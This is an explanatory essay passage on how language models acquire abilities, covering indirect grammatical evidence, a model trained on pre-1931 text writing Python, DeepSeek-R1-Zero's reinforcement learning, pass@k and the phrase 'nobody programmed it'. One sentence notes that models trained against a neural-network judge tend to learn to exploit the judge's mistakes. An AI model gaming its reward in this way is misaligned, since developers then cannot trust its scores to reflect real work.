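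Models trained without the pattern also learned a restriction on the adjective's meaning. People accept "a mere five pencils" far more readily than "a blue five pencils", because "blue" describes each pencil rather than the quantity. The models showed the same preference.

### The phrases that taught the pattern

Misra and Mahowald then looked for the indirect evidence by removing related phrases as well, one kind at a time. They repeated other text to keep the total amount the same. The candidates were:

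- Phrases like "the beautiful five days", with another word in place of "a". There were 15,781 of these.
- Phrases like "a few days" and "a couple bottles", which put "a" before a plural noun. There were 55,373.
- The same phrases together with sentences that treat a plural quantity as a single thing, such as "Five miles is a long way to go". There were 62,744 in all.
- Enough phrases with "a" followed by an adjective to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a". Adjectives were originally about 15 times as common there. This meant removing 571,874 utterances.

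Removing "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although it looks most like the target. The other three removals substantially lowered the models' scores for the pattern. Removing an equally large random set of utterances lowered the scores less, so the loss of text alone can't explain the drop.

A phrase like "a few days" probably helps because the model uses the same weights for many phrases. To predict "days" after "a few", a model has to learn that "a" can introduce a plural noun if the phrase names a quantity. Once the weights encode that, "a beautiful five days" becomes more probable too. The experiment supports this account by showing which text mattered, but it doesn't confirm the account because it doesn't show what changed inside the model.

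Removing the related phrases mattered much less when the 2,448 examples stayed in the training text. Misra and Mahowald also split the examples into two halves of 1,224, and the models generally scored new phrases higher after training on the half with more varied adjectives and nouns.

The paper calls its results an "existence proof" that a model can learn a rare pattern from more common ones. Direct examples still raised the pass rate from 47 to 70 per cent. The tests covered only the form of the phrase, so they don't show whether the models could use it correctly in a longer text.

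### Fifteen more patterns

One unusual phrase might be a special case. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure for 15 kinds of grammatical evidence, using text from English Wikipedia. They trained 160 small models, half transformers and half LSTMs, an older type of network.

The researchers tested each model on pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Here, they removed every sentence whose subject had the form "a sketch of lights", which was 18.5 per cent of the training text. The remaining text could still include such phrases in other positions, as in "She drew a sketch of lights", and the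 models could still learn from simpler sentences that a verb agrees with its subject.

On the patterns whose examples were missing, accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points for the transformers, to 68.8 per cent, and by 5.4 points for the LSTMs, but the drops varied widely. Removing sentences with subjects like "a sketch of lights" lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the transformers and 23.2 for the LSTMs. The transformers' largest drop came from removing the 0.09 per cent of sentences in which a word like "ever" follows "only". Their accuracy in scoring "Only Bill would ever complain" above "Even Bill would ever complain" fell by 29 points.

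Leaving out the examples can also weaken a skill without much effect on accuracy. The models chose correctly between "Ann thinks that she looks like Sue" and "Ann thinks that herself looks like Sue" every time, with or without direct examples in their training data. But without them, the average difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences shrank from 8.3 to less than 5, so the models were less certain of the correct choice.

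Some patterns are weak tests because the models hadn't learned them even with the examples included. In a later study with nearly identical transformers and the same text, models trained on all the examples were right about questions such as "Should I ever join?" only 31 per cent of the time. Leaving out examples can't much reduce a skill the models never learned, so the average drop of 4.6 points makes indirect evidence look somewhat more effective than it was.

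### Searching for indirect evidence

That later study is *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* by Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026). Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might help and then test each guess. Dai and colleagues instead used influence functions to search all 2.4 million training sentences for those that most supported a model's grammatical choices. For each of the same 15 patterns, they excluded the sentences containing the pattern and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the text.

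The researchers then removed those 60,000 sentences and retrained the model from scratch, with the same initial weights and the same order of sentences. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every pattern, in all five models they tested. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12, on test pairs they had not used to choose the sentences. This is much better confirmation than unlearning provided in the study of social reasoning, but it required training 270 models, which is practical only because each was small, with 67 million weights.

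Some of the influential sentences are obviously related to the pattern. In one test pair, patients either "didn't investigate themselves" or "didn't investigate itself", with a long clause between the patients and the verb. The influential sentences included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same agreement but no intervening clause. For 11 patterns, the researchers could measure how many of the pattern's structural features a sentence shared. The influential sentences had more of these features than the random ones, with a median ratio of 4.7. Shared vocabulary mattered less, since removing the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test did less damage than removing the influential ones.

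The evidence for each pattern was also fairly specific to it. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by 0.3. The evidence for related patterns overlapped by an average of 11.7 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for unrelated ones.

Dai and colleagues left the direct examples in the training text when they retrained. Their experiment therefore shows that indirect evidence matters even when a model has direct examples, but it doesn't identify what the models of Patil and colleagues relied on without them. The researchers also did not check by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed. The damage was greatest for patterns the models had barely learned, where a preference may depend on superficial features of the test sentences.

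The pattern with "only" and "ever" is an exception. The models scored 82 per cent on it, but removing the influential sentences lowered their score by 42 points more than removing random ones did. Scores on this pattern also fell the most when Patil and colleagues removed its direct examples. A model can evidently score well on a pattern while depending heavily on a small part of its training text.

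Indirect evidence is not always enough for a model to learn a construction. Dai and colleagues cite studies in which models failed to generalise to some constructions. They also say that the 2024 paper on inducing grammar from indirect evidence found only weak generalisation.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

Filters can miss examples, and they are hard to design for a skill as broad as programming. Training only on text from before the skill existed avoids both problems. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers chose this cutoff because works from before 1931 are in the public domain in the United States.

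The models, called "vintage", were trained on text that predates both electronic digital computers and Python (first released in 1991), the programming language used in the test. If a vintage model writes a working Python program, it can't be repeating one from its training text, unless some later text was included by mistake.

The test was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and an English description, and the model has to write the rest. Levine and colleagues also put several other randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples.

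This procedure relies on in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its prompt to do a task without any change to its weights. The model estimates

$$p_\theta(y \mid e_1, \dots, e_k, x)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is a possible answer and $e_1$ to $e_k$ are the examples. Adding an example to the prompt leaves the weights, $\theta$, as they were and changes only the text on which the prediction depends. When the prompt is gone, so is whatever the model took from it, and the next user starts with a model that has never encountered Python.

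Next-token training rewards this ability because documents are often consistent. A model that uses the layout of the first ten entries in a table or a dictionary can better predict the eleventh. Induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns, probably help, though nobody has yet shown that they produced talkie's programs.

Examples in a prompt can show a model which of its existing skills to use, as when three sample moves got GPT-4o to play good chess. They can also supply information the model lacks. Talkie had to get Python's notation from the prompt, but it could draw on its training for English, arithmetic and the habit of following a pattern.

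### One-line programs and a cipher

Levine and colleagues gave each model 100 attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt worked. This is a generous measure. If $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

A model that succeeds on 1 per cent of its attempts at a problem has a 63 per cent chance of solving it by this measure, which allows 100 attempts. The model doesn't have to pick out a working program, because the test runs all 100.

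Even with this allowance, the vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though their scores rose slowly with more computing power for training. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

In the most impressive example, the problem included a complete function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f". The model had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed `+ 5` to `- 5`, which is correct.

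Levine and colleagues think this success "suggests an understanding of inverse functions". That is possible, since pre-1931 books contain plenty of arithmetic in which subtraction undoes addition. But a model that copies a function and occasionally alters a character might also make the right change by chance in 100 attempts. Counting how often talkie replaced that plus sign and how often it made other small changes would help to distinguish the two explanations. So would asking it to complete the same function under a name that doesn't suggest decoding.

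### The web-trained twin

To compare talkie with a model trained on modern text, Levine and colleagues trained a twin with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The twin had an obvious advantage on HumanEval because web pages contain computer code.

But the gap on HumanEval doesn't measure the contribution of code alone, because the two training sets also differ in subjects, style of English and transcription quality. Software transcribed the old pages from scans and made many mistakes. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained with the same computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. A closer comparison would add Python programs to talkie's own text and train it again. Putting parallel documents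 back into a training set measured their contribution to translation in a similar way.

The other tests give some idea of how much the training text matters in general. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

### Checking for later text

Levine and colleagues report that talkie's training text contained some later material, although they describe vintage models as "contamination-free by construction". A library may have recorded the wrong date for a book, or an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. To catch such cases, the researchers built a classifier that looked for telltale word sequences and removed suspect documents, but it missed some. An earlier version with seven billion weights had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's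 presidency, which began in 1933, and the 13-billion version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

They also measured how much events from different decades surprised the model. For nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the New York Times, they calculated

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss on the description in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{its length in bytes}}$$

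Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. We would expect this if most of the text is old, but a few later documents could easily go unnoticed in an average over thousands of events.

For a more direct test, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026, *A Language Model from 1913*) asked several vintage models to explain historical events. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether the answers contained correct information that was not already in the question. The table includes their own model, TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913.

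| | Text ends | Earlier events recalled (%) | Later events recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 1930 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, chat version | 1913 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 13.5 | 0.2 |

When the judge also required the correct year, neither version of talkie recalled any of the 1,025 events from after 1930. The base model's result is weak evidence that its training text was clean, because it could explain few events from before 1931 either. The chat version's result is more informative, because without the year requirement it recalled more than half of the earlier events and only about nine of the later ones. Some of those nine may not come from the old text. Levine and colleagues built the chat version partly from etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but they also used a current Claude model to grade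 its answers and another to hold conversations with it. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with TypewriterLM by limiting its training answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of words like "the".

Neither team reports searching its training text for computer code, the check that matters most for the Python result. Luo and colleagues found one way that later text can get into a training set. TypewriterLM's output included information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which they traced to a series that started before 1913. The catalogue gave the year the series began, so later volumes passed the date filter. If talkie's collection includes a scientific journal misdated in the same way, the later volumes could contain programs. Talkie's poor results suggest that its training text had little or no code, but searching that text for Python's characteristic words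 and punctuation would give better evidence.

### Why talkie did not teach itself Python

A user named "puzzled" on the technology site Slashdot wrote, in *pre-1931 vintage LLM can code Python*, that the result "puts an end to the thinking that models just memorize really well". The grammar experiments support that conclusion much better than talkie does. Misra and Mahowald's models had no examples of phrases like "a beautiful five days" in their training text or in the prompt, so what they learned about the pattern must have come from other phrases and been stored in their weights. Talkie had examples of Python in its prompt, and most of what it wrote was close to something it could copy.

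The researchers chose the Python examples, put them in the prompt and picked out the programs that worked. The test did not change talkie's weights. This is another reason not to say that talkie taught itself Python. The ability that emerged from next-token training is more general. Talkie, trained on old books and newspapers, could follow the pattern of a notation invented after they were printed, and sometimes adapt it correctly.

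The grammar studies only compared the probabilities a model gave to different phrases, while HumanEval required the model to write a complete program that runs. A model may do much better at the first kind of task than at the second. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers measured the probability each model gave to suitable answers, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write the answers.

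## Step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. They try an approach, check the result and sometimes start again. Developers can train a model to do this without showing it any worked solutions. They give it questions whose answers a program can check, and reward correct answers regardless of the method used. The developers therefore engineer the goal, but the method may have emerged during this training or come from the text the model learned from earlier.

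### The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, and skipped the usual step of training on example answers because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

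Each question came inside the same short prompt. The prompt described a conversation in which an assistant thinks about the problem and then answers, with tags around the thinking and the answer. It did not include instructions to check the work or consider alternatives.

The reward gave equal weight to a correct result, which a program checked much as it did for Olmo 3, and to using the tags. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. The team avoided using another neural network as a judge because models tend to learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

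Guo and colleagues tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent. Both final scores were well above the human contestants' average.

### How a correct answer changes the weights

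For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training program then calculated an advantage for each one:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

This is the rule used for Olmo 3, except that the difference between an answer's reward and the average is divided by $s$, the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect.

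The program limits how much a single update can change each token's probability, and a small penalty discourages the model from moving far from a recent copy of itself.

The update applies to the whole answer, including the reasoning. If the model gets more questions right when it checks its work, it becomes more likely to check, although nobody rewarded checking directly.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. But R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million answers in total, so even unlikely successes had many chances to occur.

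### Longer answers and the word "wait"

R1-Zero's answers got steadily longer during training, and it seemed to check itself more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of the same paper, reports a five- to sevenfold rise in the use of ten words that three experts had chosen as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check". In one answer the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000.

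Guo and colleagues concluded that the model had developed these strategies by itself, since "we simply provide it with the right incentives". The word counts are weak support for this, because the list also included "but" and "however", which any long answer is likely to contain. And at step 8,200, close to the surge in "wait", the team doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, so the developers may have influenced when the change happened.

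R1-Zero also developed an unwanted habit of mixing English and Chinese in the same answer. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, had a language model imitate their rewrites, and trained R1 on thousands of such examples before reinforcement learning. As a result, R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that these "vivid reasoning patterns primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

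### Self-checking before reinforcement learning

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was built from, before reinforcement learning. It was given 500 problems from the MATH benchmark with R1-Zero's prompt. It already questioned its own work in some answers, writing in one, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

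The base model probably learned this from its training text. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the text came from ordinary web pages and e-books and included a good deal of mathematics and code. Some of the pages also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek had not added on purpose. The company acknowledges that its base model had therefore seen a significant amount of written-out reasoning. So R1-Zero could have inherited some of its self-checking from people who posted solutions online, and some from OpenAI's models.

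Liu and colleagues also question what the longer answers mean. The usual update rule divides an answer's effect by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 counts for −0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.000058 if it has 10,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When they removed this division, along with the division by $s$, a small Qwen model performed about as well and its wrong answers were much shorter. They did not retrain R1-Zero, so it is unclear how much of the growth in its answers' length came from dividing by length.

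The prompt can also make the gain from reinforcement learning look larger than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69 per cent of 500 MATH problems when the prompt contained only the question, but none with R1-Zero's prompt. If training starts with R1-Zero's prompt, the model's score will rise a lot, but much of that rise only restores what the model could already do. The prompt probably explains less of R1-Zero's own gain, because its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, answered questions more readily with the prompt than without it.

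### Tracing "wait" through 120 models

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote the word. Its frequency stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens in 17 of them, but accuracy on MATH problems still rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent, and it wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

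The word usually came from training text. Thirteen of 14 models used it after developers trained them on written-out reasoning, though their base models had not. Olmo 3's developers published a version from each training stage, which shows when the word appeared. The table gives results for the smaller model.

| | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | MATH problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1 |
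| After midtraining | 4.03 | 35.7 |
| Finished base model | 4.94 | 51.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 12.68 | 84.9 |

(The score of 0.1 probably reflects the prompt, since the model did much better at that stage on its developers' own mathematics tests.)

The developers deliberately included step-by-step reasoning in the midtraining text, and the model seems to have learned the word from that text. Reinforcement learning then made it more common.

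Reinforcement learning also made the word "wait" a somewhat better sign of a mistake. Kou and colleagues gave the model partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and had it continue them. Before reinforcement learning, the model soon wrote "wait" after 47 per cent of the solutions with an error and 20 per cent of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 74 and 25 per cent.

Another experiment suggests that the word itself isn't necessary. The researchers got a small Qwen model to use "Wait" constantly by training it on 512 solutions with sentences that began with the word, and then applied reinforcement learning. After 400 steps the model had stopped using the word, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent.

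A model can check its work without writing "wait", so the study traces the word more reliably than the checking itself. It also covers only models with up to 32 billion weights, working on mathematics in English.

### Why Qwen improved more than Llama

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models with 3 billion weights each, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama about 30 per cent.

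The researchers looked for four behaviors in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen's base model showed all four much more often than Llama's. It could check a result without using the word "wait", for instance by noting that a product was too high.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama, before reinforcement learning, on a small set of Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. Llama then improved as much as Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they displayed the habits. Examples with meaningless filler of the same length did not help, so the benefit didn't come from writing longer answers.

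Llama could also learn the habits from more general text. The researchers selected mathematical web pages that contained the habits, had a model rewrite the pages as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of this text before reinforcement learning. Llama again caught up with Qwen. Training on a similar amount of rewritten mathematics without the habits helped little.

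These experiments are stronger evidence than the word counts because the researchers changed the habits and measured the effect. However, they used only two small models and one game, and they relied on another language model to identify the habits, which can give misleading results. Kou and colleagues used two language models to classify whether sentences from Olmo 3 revised an earlier step. One model's classifications indicated that revisions became rarer during reinforcement learning, while human experts found that they became more common.

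Llama's improvement was partly engineered, both through the reward and through the text that made the reward effective. It is harder to tell with Qwen. Liu and colleagues suspect that its developers included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining data, but even if they did, that would not show whether anyone meant to teach the model to check its own work.

### Pass@k and what the base model can already solve

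If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens existing habits, the base model might already solve the same problems, only less often. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The test of talkie's Python programs used this measure, with 100 attempts per problem. A model that solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts, since $1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$.

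Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

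A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves problem A in 5 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, the model solves A in 90 per cent of attempts but never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45 per cent of the problems on average, compared with 3.5 per cent for the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solves 50 per cent of the problems at least once, while the base model averages more than 99 per cent.

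Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this measure. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. On AIME, it did so for five of six, excluding one unclear case. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible.

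One study concluded that the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning came from the base model and could not go beyond it. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a capability. A base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts, with no way to identify the correct answer, cannot solve it reliably. Reinforcement learning can make it reliable, and so create a capability, even if the base model could already produce every step of the solution.

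### Experiments that control what a model has already learned

Others replied that reinforcement learning could achieve more under different conditions. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, used it to train a small model for longer and on a wider range of tasks. The team reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model never solved, no matter how many attempts the base model had.

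The matter is hard to settle with models like Qwen because outsiders don't know everything in their training text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) therefore used models with controlled pretraining. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had not already covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. The update rule helps explain the second condition, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong.

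The paper argues that both sides were correct about the tasks they tested. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming problems, which pretraining covers well. Researchers who found new abilities used artificial tasks that were rare in the training text.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used chess to control what the models had learned. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, trained them on artificial examples of reasoning, and then rewarded correct solutions to puzzles. On easy puzzles, this reinforcement learning strengthened moves that the model already preferred, while on hard ones it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent.

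This result shows that reinforcement learning can produce a change much larger than a modest improvement in reliability. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can create a solution from nothing, because "almost absent" solutions were still possible. Each update also changes the model that makes the next attempts, so a solution that was extremely unlikely at first can gradually become likely enough to find.

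Pretraining still affected how much models gained from reinforcement learning. In the same study, models with longer pretraining improved faster and reached higher scores, and a model trained on mathematics followed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues had similarly found in 2025 that a small Llama model gained little from reinforcement learning until they trained it on more mathematical text.

### Models that prove open conjectures

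By late 2026 the strongest models were proving open mathematical conjectures. Yue and colleagues found limits in much smaller models in 2025, but those limits do not apply to the strongest models, which neither their study nor the later experiments tested.

An open conjecture has no published proof, so a model that proves such a conjecture can't be reciting the proof from its training text. It could still be combining techniques it learned from mathematical papers. The proof alone doesn't show whether reinforcement learning taught the model new techniques or made it better at choosing and combining those it already had.

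According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's training questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, each with a number or a formula as the answer. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. But a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and developers could use the result as a reward.

To find out how the latest models acquired this ability, outsiders would need similar details about the models' training questions and rewards. They would also need the base models, to test how often those could find a proof or a useful part of one, but the companies with the strongest models do not release their base versions.

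### Traces of next-token training in the answers

Even after reinforcement learning, a model may show signs of having learned to predict text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) proposes that language models do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where its probability should make no difference. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, like the one in talkie's Python test, because the procedure is the same whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or an odd string of words.

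The proposed explanation is that a model uses probability to decide when it is unsure. A standard formula for combining two kinds of evidence shows the effect:

$$P(a \mid q) \propto P(q \mid a)\,P(a)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is a possible answer, and $P(a)$ is its probability as text. Suppose the coded letters favour a rare word over a common one by 4 to 1, but the common word is 20 times as probable in ordinary text. The combined odds favour the common word by 5 to 1, so the model gives the wrong answer. The paper uses this reasoning to predict how models behave and does not claim that they perform the calculation.

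The explanation also predicts that the wording of the question should matter less than the wording of the answer. The model is given the question, so a rare question causes problems mainly when answering it depends on having seen that text before. In the paper's first tests, the answer's probability had a substantial effect, while the question's probability had a minor effect in only one model.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, often did better than earlier models, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. Reinforcement learning on correct answers might be expected to remove this dependence, since it rewards probable and improbable answers equally. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy was 92 per cent for the most probable messages and 47 per cent for the least probable. The effect also appeared in three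 other tasks: decoding Pig Latin, swapping certain words with the words before them, and reversing a list.

This is consistent with an origin in next-token training but doesn't prove one, because people also decode familiar phrases more easily than random strings of words, and they didn't learn language through next-token training. A stronger test would be to train two models on texts in which different phrases are common, then check whether each model is better at decoding the phrases common in its own training text.

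O1 is several generations old, so its scores do not show how strong the effect is in the reasoning models of late 2026. Accuracy may no longer reveal the effect, because a model that decodes every message correctly will score 100 per cent on both probable and improbable messages. The number of reasoning tokens could be a more sensitive measure. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable, and a newer model might do the same even if it always answered correctly.

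## What it means to say that nobody programmed a capability

DeepSeek's engineers wrote no rule that made R1-Zero check its work. But they did write the program that rewarded correct answers, and the model's earlier training text contained worked solutions in which people checked theirs. Whether anyone programmed the habit depends on what "programmed" covers. Someone who says that nobody programmed a capability could mean any of these things:

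- Nobody wrote rules for it.
- Nobody chose training text with it in mind.
- Nobody rewarded it.
- Nobody foresaw it.

One of these claims can be true when others are false. In the table, "yes" means that somebody did it.

| | Wrote rules | Chose text for it | Rewarded it | Foresaw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pocket calculator's arithmetic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chess-GPT's legal moves | No | Yes | No | Yes |
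| Olmo 3's mathematics | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long wrong answers from a small Qwen model | No | No | Yes, by accident | Apparently not |

The long wrong answers came partly from an update rule that developers wrote, though they probably didn't intend this effect. Explicit rules can also produce results their author didn't expect. Mark Riedl's lyric generator had a rule for choosing rhymes, yet it rhymed "this" with "Alusuisse".

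People often take "nobody programmed this capability" to mean that the training text contained nothing on the subject. That stronger claim is usually false, as it was in the Bengali broadcast. The model trained on text from before 1931 comes closest to a real example, but it had Python programs in its prompt.

### Senator Murphy on ChatGPT and chemistry

In March 2023 Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, made several of these claims in one tweet about ChatGPT. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that every sentence was incorrect and gave her reasons in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023). She was right about most of the tweet, but one sentence is true in a narrow sense.

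People trained ChatGPT to predict the next token in vast amounts of text, as Melanie Mitchell explained in The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom*, so Murphy was wrong to say that it "taught itself to do advanced chemistry." Reinforcement learning is a little closer to self-teaching, because the model learns from its own answers, but developers still choose the questions and decide how to score the answers. Some critics also denied that ChatGPT understood chemistry, which is a separate question from where its answers came from. The strongest models can now do much more than ChatGPT could in 2023.

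Murphy's next sentence was "It wasn't built into the model." This is true only before training, when the model's weights are random numbers. The training data included a lot of text about chemistry, as Melanie Mitchell points out, so the claim is false of the finished model. Outsiders couldn't check the data because OpenAI had not disclosed its sources, but any large collection of web pages contains chemistry.

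He went on, "Nobody programmed it to learn complicated chemistry." This is probably true if "programmed" means writing explicit rules. The next-token objective has no term for chemistry, and there is no sign that OpenAI wrote rules for predicting reactions. But it is unclear whether the company chose text or rewarded answers with chemistry in mind, so the claim is unproven if "programmed" includes those choices.

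The next sentence, "It decided to teach itself, then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked," is the least defensible. OpenAI decided to train the model and release it, whether or not a language model can have intentions. Emily Bender told Gizmodo (2023) that ChatGPT answers questions from the public "because OpenAI put that kind of interface on it".

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI policy, told VentureBeat that ChatGPT's interface encouraged this kind of mistake. It displayed three dots, as if it were thinking, and showed its words one at a time, as if someone were typing. The dots were purely a design choice, but the words appeared gradually partly because the model produces text one token at a time.

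Murphy replied that he was using shorthand and knew that AI doesn't teach itself the way a human does. "Taught itself" could pass as shorthand for learning from text without a human tutor, but "decided" is harder to defend because it leaves out OpenAI, which a senator could regulate. Murphy accused his critics of trying to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology". Melanie Mitchell found this ironic, since she and many of the other critics also wanted technology companies to be more transparent and accountable.

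### "Programmed directly" and Claude's arithmetic

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) makes the more careful claim that models like Claude "aren't programmed directly by humans" but are trained on large amounts of data, and that they learn their own strategies during training. The word "directly" limits the claim to written rules, and the mention of data identifies a source for the abilities.

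Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 using a method that nobody at Anthropic designed. One set of features estimates the approximate size of the sum while another works out its last digit. If the sum is in the nineties and ends in 5, it must be 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of adding.

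According to the same article, Anthropic did deliberately train Claude to decline questions it can't answer, because next-token training always rewards a guess. Training produced the mechanism behind this behaviour, which the researchers found inside the model. Features for declining are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in response to the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, Claude said that he played chess.

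The phrase "aren't programmed directly" is therefore accurate, even though Anthropic did shape what Claude does. Anthropic also says that it doesn't understand how its models do most of what they do. That is a separate point, because a company can aim for a behaviour and get it without knowing how the model produces it.

### The "secret language" of September 2026

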